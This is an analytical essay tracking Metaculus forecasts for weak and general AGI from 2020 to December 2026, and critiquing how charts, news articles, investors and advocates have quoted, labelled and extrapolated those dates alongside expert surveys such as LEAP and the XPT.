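The table below collects the dated readings for both questions, with the middle half in brackets where the source gives it. Most come from captures. The two 2022 readings that show the general question's forecast moving earlier come from Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), the article behind the chart discussed below. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, gave both medians only as time from the day of writing, 24 March 2023, so those dates are approximate. The pair for June 2025 comes from the side panel of an older question that Metaculus (2020) opened, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves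 the general question's page from 15 March 2026.

| Day of reading | Weak question | General question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| March 2022 | – | 2058 | Our World in Data |
| 19 April 2022, 2 p.m. | November 2032 | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
| July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | 2040 | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]*; Our World in Data |
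| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | Leong |
| 2023, by mid-July | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 11 December 2026 (10 September 2025 – 5 October 2029) | – | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 (10 October 2026 – 18 April 2038) | Metaculus |
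| June 2025 | 3 February 2027 | July 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (28 December 2025 – 9 May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (9 January 2026 – 5 June 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (13 October 2028 – June 2045) | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
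| Spring 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (11 November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 (possibly July) | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 – 1 November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 – October 2036) | Metaculus |
| 6 December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

The Metaculus dates have moved both earlier and later, though people often describe them as only moving earlier. That description is roughly true of 2022 and early 2023. But the general median went from April 2030 in February 2025 to July 2033 by about June of that year, stayed near there for a year, and moved earlier again in the second half of 2026. The median dates recorded in February 2025 and on 6 December 2026 differ by only eleven days. Someone who compared just those two would conclude that nothing had changed in between, while comparing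 October 2025 with December 2026 would lead them to report that the forecast had moved three years earlier.

The weak median has changed even more oddly. It was a little over two years away in March 2023, and about two years away in both October 2025 and June 2026. For most of that time the date moved later about as fast as time passed, so "forecasters put weak AGI about two years away" would have been accurate in both 2023 and 2026, for dates three years apart. Only the latest reading differs, at 10 months away (13 if the capture is from July).

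Forecast dates should move somewhat later over time, even if forecasters never change their minds about AI. The October 2026 forecast for the general question gives a 25% chance that a qualifying system will arrive by 26 March 2028. If that day comes with no such system and no other relevant news, the first 25% drops out and the remaining 75% has to be rescaled to 100%. The new median is the date at which the old curve reached 62.5%, which is around 2033 if the probability between the old median and upper quartile is spread evenly. The median would have moved nearly three years later because time had passed.

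This effect explains only part of the rise in 2025. The same arithmetic, applied to the February 2025 forecast, gives a shift of about ten months by June, but the median moved 39 months. The rest must come from forecasters who changed their views or new ones who held different views. About 300 people joined the general question between February and October 2025, and they could have had a large effect because recent forecasts are weighted so heavily.

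The table can also be used to check other people's charts. *AGI Timelines*, the newsletter issue that misread the lower quartile, included a chart of the "AGI median" falling from 2060 in 2020 to 2031 in February 2026. The median on the general question was April 2033 on 26 February and September 2032 in mid-March. The newsletter's lower quartile of 2027 was also about two years too early. Both numbers fit the forecast from the turn of 2024–25 much better, which gave a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, so the writer may have used figures that were more than a year old.

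### A chart of 1,128 people

The table's late-2022 reading of 2040 has stayed in circulation for years through a chart by Max Roser of Our World in Data, a website that publishes data on large global problems. Roser put three kinds of evidence side by side to show what people who had studied the question expected.

The largest group is 812 AI experts from three surveys, carried out in 2018, 2019 and 2022. The chart has a line for each expert at the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. In the 2022 survey, half of the 356 experts who answered gave a date before 2061. The second group is 315 Metaculus forecasters, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2040. The last source is a study by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system and when that much would be affordable. In 2022 she moved her central estimate from 2050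 to 2040, so the chart contains 2040 twice, once from Metaculus and once from Cotra. The total of 1,128 people is 812 plus 315 plus Cotra.

Roser's notes show that the Our World in Data chart uses the general Metaculus question. One note mentions the question on "weakly General AI" as another relevant question, and another gives the charted question's median as 2058 in March 2022 and 2040 in July. This agrees with Hadshar, who read 2040 for the general question on 31 October 2022. Our World in Data quotes the question as being about an AGI "devised, tested, and publicly announced", but those words are in both questions' titles and don't identify which one Roser used.

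Roser reported the figure accurately, with one small slip. He wrote that the forecasters saw a "50/50-chance" by 2040, gave November 2022 as the time of writing, and sent readers to the question page for the definition. But he wrote in the text that the forecast shortened by "about a decade" in the spring of 2022, while his own note shows a drop of 18 years.

#### Who counts as an expert

Someone who sees only the chart and its title will take 2040 for an expert estimate. The article's title refers to "experts in artificial intelligence", and the chart is titled "When do experts expect Artificial General Intelligence". But more than a quarter of the people in the chart are Metaculus users, whom Roser describes as "not experts in AI" but as people who put their effort into forecasting well. He had a sensible reason to include them, because expertise in a technology does not make someone good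 at predicting it. His example is Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that man would not fly for 50 years and flew two years later.

Roser also warned that the definitions "differ very much" between the studies. In the 2022 survey, machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2019 survey, they had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. In the 2018 survey, they had to match a typical human at 99% of paid tasks. Cotra meant a system that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Roser pointed out that passing Metaculus's four tests would matter much less to the world than what Cotra had in mind.

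Small changes in wording can shift the results of an expert survey by decades. Roser reports that an earlier edition of the 2022 survey gave 2061 for machines that can do every task but 2138 for machines that can do every occupation, though the two questions are logically almost the same. In the 2019 survey, experts gave 2050 when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, and the equivalent of 2070 when asked for the chance by a given year. The Metaculus date and the 2022 survey differ by 21 years, about the size of gap that rephrasing a question can produce, so the chart is weak evidence that forecasters were more optimistic about AI progress than researchers.

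Roser did not always follow his own warning. In his closing points he writes that most of "those who study this question" see a 50% chance of transformative AI within 50 years, but Cotra was the only person in the chart who had forecast transformative AI.

### The copies

Singularity Hub, a technology news site, ran the article in December 2022. The general median was 2040 on 31 October, the nearest earlier reading, so this copy was probably close to correct when it was published.

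The Our World in Data version is dated 7 February 2023. Aldred (2023), in *AI timelines*, reproduced the chart on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day, and the World Economic Forum republished the text that month as Roser's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*. All three versions still had 2040. The Metaculus median was 2040 on 31 October 2022 and about 2033 on 24 March 2023, so in February it could have been anywhere from 2040 to several years earlier. The 2040 figure was badly out of date within seven weeks of the article's official date.

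The World Economic Forum's copy is worse than the original in two other ways. It leaves out Roser's notes and appendix, although the text still refers readers to the appendix. Without the notes, readers can't tell from the page which of the two questions the 2040 date belongs to. The editors also added a summary at the top, stating that the chart "shows the responses of experts" and that 90% "believe it's plausible" that the AI transformation could happen within 100 years. The 90% comes from the 2022 survey, where that share of the experts gave a date within a century for even odds of human-level AI, which is a much stronger statement than calling it plausible.

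A later copy is on Wikimedia Commons, the image library that Wikipedia draws on. A user uploaded the chart there on 20 October 2024 as Roser's *When do experts expect Artificial General Intelligence*, and articles on the English and German Wikipedias use it. The general median had been October 2031 in 2023 and was April 2030 four months after the upload, so the Metaculus date on the chart was already eight to ten years later than the current median when it was uploaded. The description on Commons mentions the 315 Metaculus forecasters but leaves out the date of their forecast, November 2022, which would have shown readers that the figure was old.

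Nothing suggests that Our World in Data has updated the chart. The Commons upload, taken from its page in late 2024, shows the same 1,128 people, and the article still gives November 2022 as the time of writing. The article is hardly misleading, since readers can see its age. But by December 2026 the chart's Metaculus date was about ten years later than the live one, so anyone who relied on the picture alone would have thought forecasters expected AGI much later than they did.

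### Extending the line

A chart of the median over time shows the age of each reading, but it also tempts people to extend the line. In autumn 2022, Return's *When will a human level AI be built?* predicted that AGI would arrive by 2025, based on "looking at Metaculus trends and squinting". The weak median was then 2028 and had been falling. The essay estimated that the trend line would reach "2025 by 2025", though it acknowledged that it is foolish to expect any trend to continue in a straight line. Throughout 2025, the weak median was between late 2026 and late 2027.

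A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* did the same more carefully for the general question. The commenter plotted the median against the day of the forecast, fitted a straight line, and found that the median was moving 5.5 years earlier per year. Such a line must eventually reach a day on which forecasters would expect AGI that same day, in this case 9 October 2025. Using only forecasts from 2022 onwards, the median moved 16 years earlier per year and that day was 31 October 2023. The commenter added that the choice of model "can sometimes preordain the conclusion".

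Both days passed without AGI by the question's criteria, and three weeks after the first, the general median was June 2033. Fitting the recent data closely did not make a line's prediction reliable. A line that falls by 5.5 years a year and meets the present in October 2025 must have been at about 2040 in late March 2023, seven years above the actual median. The steeper line fitted far better, at about 2033, but its prediction failed two years sooner.

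Another commenter saw a single steep revision in early 2022, then a noisy and nearly flat stretch, rather than a steady trend that could be extrapolated.

#### ARK Invest's two lines

The American investment firm ARK Invest brought an extrapolation of this kind to a larger audience in *Big Ideas 2024* (2024). A chart in the report, headed "AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated", uses Metaculus data up to 3 January 2024. It plots the expected number of years until a general AI system on a logarithmic scale, so a fall from 80 to 40 takes up as much height as one from 8 to 4. The number drops from 80 years to 50, 34, 18 and then 8, with labels marking the arrival of GPT-3, LaMDA 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Two lines extend from there towards 2030, one for the case that the "forecast is well-tuned" and one for the case that "forecast error continues".

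The early part of the curve can't come from forecasts on the general question, which opened in August 2020, three months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. ARK Invest says in the small print that it derived some of the values from forecasts for "a weaker benchmark", presumably the weak question. But the weak median in early 2020 was 2050, or 30 years away, so ARK Invest must have added about 50 years to reach 80, and it doesn't explain how on the chart.

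A chart of years remaining also falls simply because time passes. Between February 2025 and December 2026 the general median hardly moved, but the time remaining shrank by a third, from 5.1 years to 3.4. On a logarithmic scale, that looks like substantial progress. The 80,000 Hours graph on which AGI drops from 50 years away to five has the same problem.

The idea of a continuing "forecast error" is also peculiar. Nobody can yet measure how wrong the 2020 forecasts were, because the question is still open. The chart shows how much forecasters revised them. Treating those revisions as errors means assuming that the latest forecast is correct, yet the second line is based on the assumption that the latest forecast is far too late.

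Enough time has passed to compare both lines with Metaculus's later forecasts. For one line, the table starts at 8 years in January 2024 and continues the past fall in the forecast time to AGI, which was about tenfold in four years. For the other, the time remaining falls by one year each calendar year.

| Day | Years left if "error continues" | Years left if "well-tuned" | Years left on Metaculus |
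|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 30 October 2025 | 2.8 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| 6 December 2026 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 |

The Metaculus figure started between the two lines, rose above both, and then fell back between them. An investor who picked either line in early 2024 would have been off by at least 1.4 years in late 2025.

#### Can anyone foresee the revisions?

Extending the line assumes that forecasters will keep revising in the same direction at the same speed. In principle they shouldn't, because someone who expects to bring a date forward next year already has a reason to do it now. The slogan for this in the LessWrong discussion is "update all the way". One commenter replied that most people could not have done so earlier, because reports about systems like GPT-4 sounded like any other hype until the public could try them, and people could tell the real advances from the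 duds only by using them. If that is right, forecasters have an understandable reason to lag behind the technology, and a run of revisions in one direction would be unsurprising.

One Metaculus question directly tested whether forecasters could predict how the AGI date would move. It opened in July 2020 and is the source of the June 2025 side panel. Participants predicted the date by which top forecasters, when asked on 1 July 2022, would expect the first AGI. Forecasting closed on 26 April 2022, during that spring's steep fall in the forecast date. The 81 participants had a median of May 2035, with a middle half from May 2031 to October 2040. The answer was June 2030, so with only nine weeks to go they had underestimated the fall by five years. Someone who had simply extended the trend might well have done better.

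In 2025 the opposite happened, and people who extended the line missed a three-year rise in the median. The median's past direction is at best weak evidence of where it will go next, and a chart of it shows what some people thought at various times, not when AGI will arrive.

### A citation that keeps

A date from Metaculus will go stale however carefully the writer quotes it, but a good citation lets later readers see that it has. It needs the question, with its number, because the titles are so alike. It needs the word "median" and the middle half, taken from the same page on the same day. The page of 6 December 2026 gives a newer median than the October capture, and it would be tempting to pair that with October's range, but the result would be a forecast that Metaculus never published. The number of forecasters is worth including mainly because it helps to date the reading. Month and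 year are precise enough for the forecast itself. The reading needs its exact day, together with a link to a capture, since the live page will soon show something else. Where the day is in doubt, as it is for the latest complete reading, the citation should give the date as the capture's:

> On Metaculus question 5121, about the first "general" AI system, the median date was November 2030, with a middle half from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,900 people had forecast. (Capture dated 26 October 2026, possibly from July.)

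## How news reports have presented the dates

Reporters usually quote a Metaculus date in a sentence or two, which leaves room for the year and a brief description of who made the forecast. The description matters because readers will trust "experts" or "superforecasters" more than "users of a website".

Five web searches in late 2026, two of them naming The Economist and Vox, found only one news outlet's own report of a Metaculus AGI date, the 2023 article by The Decoder. The search was too short to rule out reports by other outlets, and the examples below are not a representative sample. The other examples are a republished essay and two web pages from 2026: a Manifold market description, *Will AI achieve AGI*, and a Longterm Wiki reference page, *AGI Timeline*.

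| Page | Written | Date given | Words for the forecasters | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | 2023 | January 2026 (weak), October 2031 (general) | "online forecasting community" | Described, with errors |
| World Economic Forum | February 2023 | 2040 | "experts", in the editors' summary | Left to the question page |
| Longterm Wiki | January 2026 | November 2027 | "Expert forecasts and prediction markets" | None in the summary |
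| *Will AI achieve AGI* | Early 2026 | October 2032 | "experts", in a heading | Link to question 5121 |

The Decoder's opening sentence, the Manifold description and Longterm Wiki's summary all give the date without a middle half.

The Manifold description is otherwise the most careful of the four. It uses the word "median", links to the right question, and gives the number of forecasters and roughly when the median was read. The date is also consistent with the general question's history, since it falls between the medians from late February and mid-March 2026.

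Longterm Wiki's summary is the least careful. It says forecasts suggest a 50% chance of AGI "by 2030-2045", then gives a Metaculus date of November 2027, which is outside that range because it comes from the weak question. It also says the Metaculus forecast dropped "from 50 years to 5 years", although November 2027 was less than two years away when the editors last changed the page.

### What the labels get wrong

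"Experts" is the most common label in these examples. The Manifold author listed Metaculus under "What experts say", directly below a survey of 738 machine learning researchers. 80,000 Hours introduces its review of AGI forecasts as the views of "five different types of experts". Roser included forecasters on the grounds that experts in a subject are not necessarily good at predicting it, and some evidence supports this. The social scientist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003 and found that they often did no better than chance. But most readers will take "AI experts" to mean people who work on AI, and those people have given much later dates in surveys.

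Calling Metaculus forecasters "superforecasters" would be a more specific mistake. Tetlock's team gave that name to people who did consistently well in a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2010. Metaculus doesn't require a record like that to forecast on its AGI questions. Its nearest equivalent is its Pro Forecasters, who need at least 75 resolved questions in several subject areas and a year of experience, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*, but the AGI dates don't come from that group. None of the examples above makes this mistake, but it would have been a large one in October 2022, when, as Hadshar reports, the XPT's superforecasters gave a date 20 years later than the general question's median, even though their list of tests was easier.

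Calling Metaculus a "prediction market" wrongly suggests that someone has money at stake. It can also lead readers to a different site with a different date. In April 2026, Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general question had an "expected" date of 2036, about four years later than the Metaculus median that spring, which was August 2032. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Manifold's is an average.

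The phrase "Metaculus predicts" leaves out the 50% probability and makes the forecast sound like the company's own view. Readers may also confuse the forecast with the discontinued Metaculus Prediction.

A blogger for the Lifeboat Foundation reposted the opening of The Decoder's article, in which Metaculus "currently predicts" weak human-like AI in January 2026, and commented, "Im still in the 2029 camp." The blogger evidently thought both dates referred to the same thing and that 2029 was the more cautious forecast. But the median for Metaculus's general AI question was October 2031 at the time, so if the blogger meant anything like general AI, 2029 was earlier than Metaculus's median.

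The Improve the News Foundation's *Metaculus* page, on a news site, has a better short label. It reports a 10% chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan or a blockade during 2026, "according to the Metaculus prediction community". That wording includes the probability, the event, the period and who made the forecast. (The site is connected to Metaculus, which uses the site's software to match news stories to forecasting questions.) An AGI date needs a little more explanation, because "AGI" describes the event less clearly than "blockade" does.

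### TIME's comparison without Metaculus

Not all news reports on AGI forecasts use Metaculus. In *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, a TIME article published on 19 January, Henshall (2024) compared three other sources.

| Source | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| A model by Epoch, a research nonprofit | AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution if widely used | 2033 |
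| A survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project, in autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | 2047 |
| 31 superforecasters in the XPT, 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, affirms that AGI exists | 2070 |

Epoch's researchers started from scaling laws, the measured relationships between the computing power used to train a language model and how well it predicts text. They assumed that a model able to reproduce a kind of text almost flawlessly could also do the work behind it, so one that could reproduce scientific papers could replace scientists. They used the expected growth in computing power to calculate when a model would reach that point. Epoch's associate director told Henshall that its researchers tended to expect slower progress than this calculation suggested.

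Henshall explained what each source meant by AGI or its equivalent, and he reported how widely the researchers disagreed. About 10% of them gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2030, while 18% expected it only after 2100. He also quoted Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT. Karger said that superforecasters had been reasonably accurate up to about two years ahead, but that nobody knew whether that accuracy extended to questions like AGI. The same uncertainty applies to the Metaculus crowd's AGI forecasts.

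Despite this care, the article's ranking depends on choices that TIME's readers couldn't see. The survey had a second definition of advanced AI, under which machines could take over every occupation rather than every task. The researchers gave even odds of that only by 2116, according to *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. With that answer in the table, the researchers would have been the most sceptical group by 46 years, and Henshall would probably have needed to say so under the heading "The superforecasters are skeptical".

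The 2070 date is also less reliable than it looks, because TIME had to estimate when the probability would reach 50%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters gave probabilities of 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2077, so TIME presumably used some other curve, which Henshall does not explain in the text. He could have avoided the calculation by using the tournament's question about a list of tests, where the superforecasters' median was 2060.

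At the start of January 2024, the forecast on Metaculus's general AGI question was around 2032, slightly earlier than the date from Epoch's model and 38 years earlier than TIME's date for the superforecasters. Had TIME included this forecast, its readers would have seen two groups of forecasters, both with claims to a good record, who disagreed by decades. Henshall's account of forecasters as the sceptical side of the debate depended partly on which ones he included.

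### Kevin Roose's column

In March 2025, Kevin Roose wrote in The New York Times that people should start preparing immediately for AGI, which he described as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks a human can do". The column, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*, does not mention Metaculus. Roose relied on the heads of AI companies, such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who put AGI "three to five years away". He accepted that executives might profit from exaggerating, so he also pointed to people outside the companies, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

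The date in Roose's opening is easy to misquote. He believed that in 2026 or 2027, or possibly in 2025, one or more companies would *claim* to have created AGI, and he expected arguments about whether the claim was right. Metaculus had a question about whether a major AI lab would claim during 2025 to have developed AGI, which is much closer to Roose's prediction than either AGI question. Metaculus showed a 1% chance of this in late October 2025, but only two months of the year were left, so the figure is little help in judging how reasonable Roose's "possibly" had been in March.

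Further down, Roose did give a date for AGI itself, writing that preparation would make sense even if AGI arrived "in 2036, rather than 2026". The month before, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast on the general question ran from October 2026 to April 2038. His expected year, 2026, was close to the early end of that range, and his fallback, 2036, was about two years before the late end.

Quoting this forecast would have given Roose the independent evidence he was looking for, from people with no obvious stake in the AI companies. It would also have weakened his case slightly, because the forecast gave only about a one in four chance of AGI by the year he expected. His argument for preparing early would still have held, because he had written it to apply even if he was off by ten years.

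### 2030 or 2050

The choice of source makes an even bigger difference in late 2026. On 6 December, the median on Metaculus' general question was April 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Those figures come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

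Newspapers could have run "Forecasters see even odds of AGI by 2030" and "Experts expect AGI around 2050" in the same week, each with a respectable source. A reporter who called the Metaculus users "experts" would have attributed to experts a date 20 years earlier than the one a panel of actual experts had given.

The definitions are very different. For LEAP, AGI is a commercially available system that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile, measured by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each one, and running it must cost at most five times as much as the human labour. A single stubborn profession would be enough to hold AGI back. On Metaculus, a system needs one successful demonstration on each of four tests, at any price, and doesn't have to be for sale. But it does have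 to assemble a model car, whereas LEAP requires no physical work at all. (Even the institute loosens its definition when summarising it. A footnote to the post has "top human performance" where the definition has the 90th percentile.)

LEAP's dates are also conditional, which a headline would probably omit. The institute first asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. It then asked what year this would happen if it did, and the experts' median answer was 2050. Metaculus forecasts include the possibility that AGI never comes, so the panel's answers need adjusting before a comparison. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 turns these into 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance then reaches 50% in about 2057, so the gap between the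 sources is nearer 27 years than 20. This is approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

The survey's age accounts for little of the gap. When the panel answered in spring 2026, the Metaculus median was August 2032, still about 18 years before LEAP's unadjusted date of 2050.

The sources still disagree when reports quote the spread. The latest middle half for Metaculus' general question ends in October 2036, and the LEAP experts' middle half begins in 2039, so the two ranges don't overlap, even before adjusting for the 80%.

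Nobody seems to have asked the same group both questions, so it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters. The definitions probably account for a good part of it, since the XPT's superforecasters thought a machine would pass a list of tests well before AI could do all human work cheaply. But LEAP's definition is narrower than all human work, and the people who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus may expect faster progress than LEAP's panel does.

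Other sources offer still more dates to choose from. Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compared LEAP with two sources that gave much earlier dates. One was the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, who ended his list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". The other was the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo.

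| Forecast | Date | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | 2027 | "AGI", with no definition |
| Metaculus, weak question, October 2026 (possibly July) | September 2027 | Four tests, all possible on a screen |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 2028 | AI that can replace the people who write code at an AI lab |
| Metaculus, general question, 6 December 2026 | April 2030 | Four harder tests, including the model car |
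| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | Nearly all non-physical professional work, at limited cost |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | The same |

Benaich grades his own predictions every year. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee points out that the AGI prediction will be hard to grade because it doesn't define AGI. A journalist could cite the weak question's date as support for "AGI 2027", but only by assuming that the question's four tests match whatever Benaich meant by AGI.

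Recent results give some reason to doubt the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The result favours Todd's own view, since he argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also says his own forecasts were too slow.

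The LEAP survey contains a small example of the same thing. The research group METR measures the longest software task an AI model can complete with 80% success, based on how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the rise the experts expected over eight months had happened within three weeks.

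This is a reason to expect LEAP's dates to move earlier, but it doesn't show that 2030 is right. AI has improved fastest at software, but LEAP's definition covers every non-physical occupation. The Metaculus crowd may also have been too slow. Early in Todd's 18 months, it moved the general date about three years later.

### What Metaculus tells journalists

Reporters can look for advice on quoting forecasts on Metaculus's "For Journalists" page, which is linked from the foot of its site. The site's FAQ has no such advice, but Metaculus calls itself a "prediction aggregator" there, a term reporters can use to describe it. Metaculus also states in the FAQ that only the resolution criteria count when a question resolves, so a reporter who takes a definition of AGI from the background text may describe something that the forecast isn't about.

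In a passage about essays that explain forecasts, Metaculus concedes that "a quantified forecast in isolation may not provide the information" that decision-makers need. In *Predictions as Public Works Project*, a post written for Metaculus, Chevalier says that the barrier to using forecasts is very high and that newcomers don't know what to do with a forecast of 75%. An AGI date is even harder to use, because people quote it without a percentage.

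Metaculus also seeks press coverage. In a job advertisement titled *Communications Generalist*, it compared itself to Wikipedia and Our World in Data and sought someone to handle press work and pitch stories to science, technology and politics reporters. In October 2025 its page footers listed Forbes, Scientific American, TIME, Vox, Yale News and Nature, presumably because they had covered or cited it. The list doesn't show that any of them quoted an AGI date, and TIME's best-known opportunity to do so, its 2024 comparison, left Metaculus out.

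Metaculus hosted the 2025 forecasting questions of Vox's Future Perfect team and offered $2,500 in prizes to users who predicted alongside the journalists. The notice appeared with the Metaculus question *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* In the October 2026 capture, that question had a median of February 2028. A hurried reporter could mistake this for a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but it is for the start of a huge project to build AGI.

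A news story has no room for the full citation, but it can give the parts readers most need in one sentence: "Users of the forecasting website Metaculus, which anyone can join, give even odds that by April 2030 a single AI system will have passed four set tests, including holding a long conversation and building a model car." A second sentence could add that a panel of experts, using a broader definition, put AGI around 2050.

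## How lab staff, career advisers and campaigners argue from the dates

Reporters mostly quote a Metaculus date to tell readers what forecasters think. Career advisers and campaigners want people to do something about AI, so they use the date as a premise. Some argue that AGI is near, so people should act now. Others argue that the forecast dates keep getting earlier, so AGI will probably arrive even sooner than the latest forecast suggests. A third argument is that even neutral forecasters agree with the AI companies, so the companies' dates can't be mere hype.

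People who argue from the dates mostly mention AI company staff as a group that forecasters supposedly agree with. None of the examples below is an essay by a current or former AI company employee, and it is unclear how many such essays cite Metaculus.

### AGI is near, so act now

This argument has three premises, although people often state only the first:

1. There is a substantial chance of AGI within a few years.
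2. AGI could do great harm if nobody has prepared for it.
3. Preparation takes years, so it has to start before anyone can be sure.

The median is evidence only for the first premise, and only for AI that passes the question's four tests. In March 2023, the post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* suggested that the medians might be a "fire alarm" for AGI. The commenter David Mathers replied that the tests are not very important in themselves, and that people presume passing them goes along with "the transformative stuff we actually care about", such as automating all labour or scientific research.

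The argument doesn't need even odds, though. In the discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, one participant considered a survey in which 76% of experts thought current methods unlikely to lead to AGI. Most of those experts could still see a chance of 10% or more, the participant replied, and that would be enough to justify the effort. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point with an aeroplane. If 30% of experts say that it will explode and 70% say that it won't, nobody should conclude that there is no consensus and therefore nothing to do. (The analogy takes the second premise for granted, because a Metaculus date is a forecast of the plane's arrival, not of an explosion.)

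Someone who thinks a 10% chance is enough to make their case should quote an early part of the forecast. The earliest date that Metaculus prints is the lower quartile, which was 26 March 2028 for the general question in the October 2026 capture. Quoting the median makes the case seem to depend on even odds, so the case appears to fail whenever the median moves a few years later, as happened in 2025.

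Timing matters more to someone choosing how to spend the next few years. If the probability within each quartile is spread evenly over time, the October forecast gives about a 54% chance that a system will pass the general question's tests before a student who starts a five-year doctorate in October 2026 finishes it. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only about a 20% chance of their version of AGI by 2039. The student's decision depends much more on which source and definition to trust than on whether Metaculus's date is 2030 or 2031.

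A reader ran into a similar problem in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a forum discussion that appears to date from the winter of 2022–23. The reader found a forecast of 2038 for the first general AI system, eleven years after weak AGI, but another that put superintelligence only about ten months after "the first AGI". Counting those ten months from weak AGI would have meant planning for superintelligence around 2028, ten years before the forecast date for a system that only had to pass four tests.

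The person who replied called this an inconsistency in the Metaculus forecasts. On LessWrong, one commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* attributed it to different criteria, but another answered that the wait for superintelligence should still be at least as long as the wait for general AI. In late October 2025, the page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) showed a forecast of 32.8 months from weak AGI to superintelligence, but 68 months between the median dates for weak and general AGI. This mismatch of about three years had shrunk to ten months by the October 2026 capture.

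#### How good are the crowd's AI forecasts?

The same reply on career advice also made the broader complaint that nobody had ever shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long spans, especially for an event with no base rate (no record of how often similar things have happened). In the 2023 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one commenter said Metaculus's AGI forecasts were no more reliable than chance. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, looked up the community prediction's average Brier scores on resolved yes-or-no questions.

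| Time before the question resolved | Error, all questions | Error, AI questions | Number of AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 0.198 | 46 |
| 1 month | 0.112 | 0.205 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 0.240 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 0.254 | 13 |

The crowd's forecasts on AI a year ahead scored slightly worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. This result comes from only 13 questions, so a few surprises could account for it. The discontinued Metaculus Prediction scored a much better 0.107 on the same questions, which suggests that some of the site's users had useful knowledge that the simpler combined forecast failed to capture.

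"Chance" also has no clear meaning for a date. Gabriel Mukobi pointed out in the same discussion that spreading the probability of AGI evenly over all future years would obviously do worse than Metaculus. He treated the forecasts as a rough average of what informed people think, which is useful to know but no reason to stop thinking for oneself. On that view, the median is a reason to take the first premise seriously but doesn't establish that it is true.

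### The 80,000 Hours review

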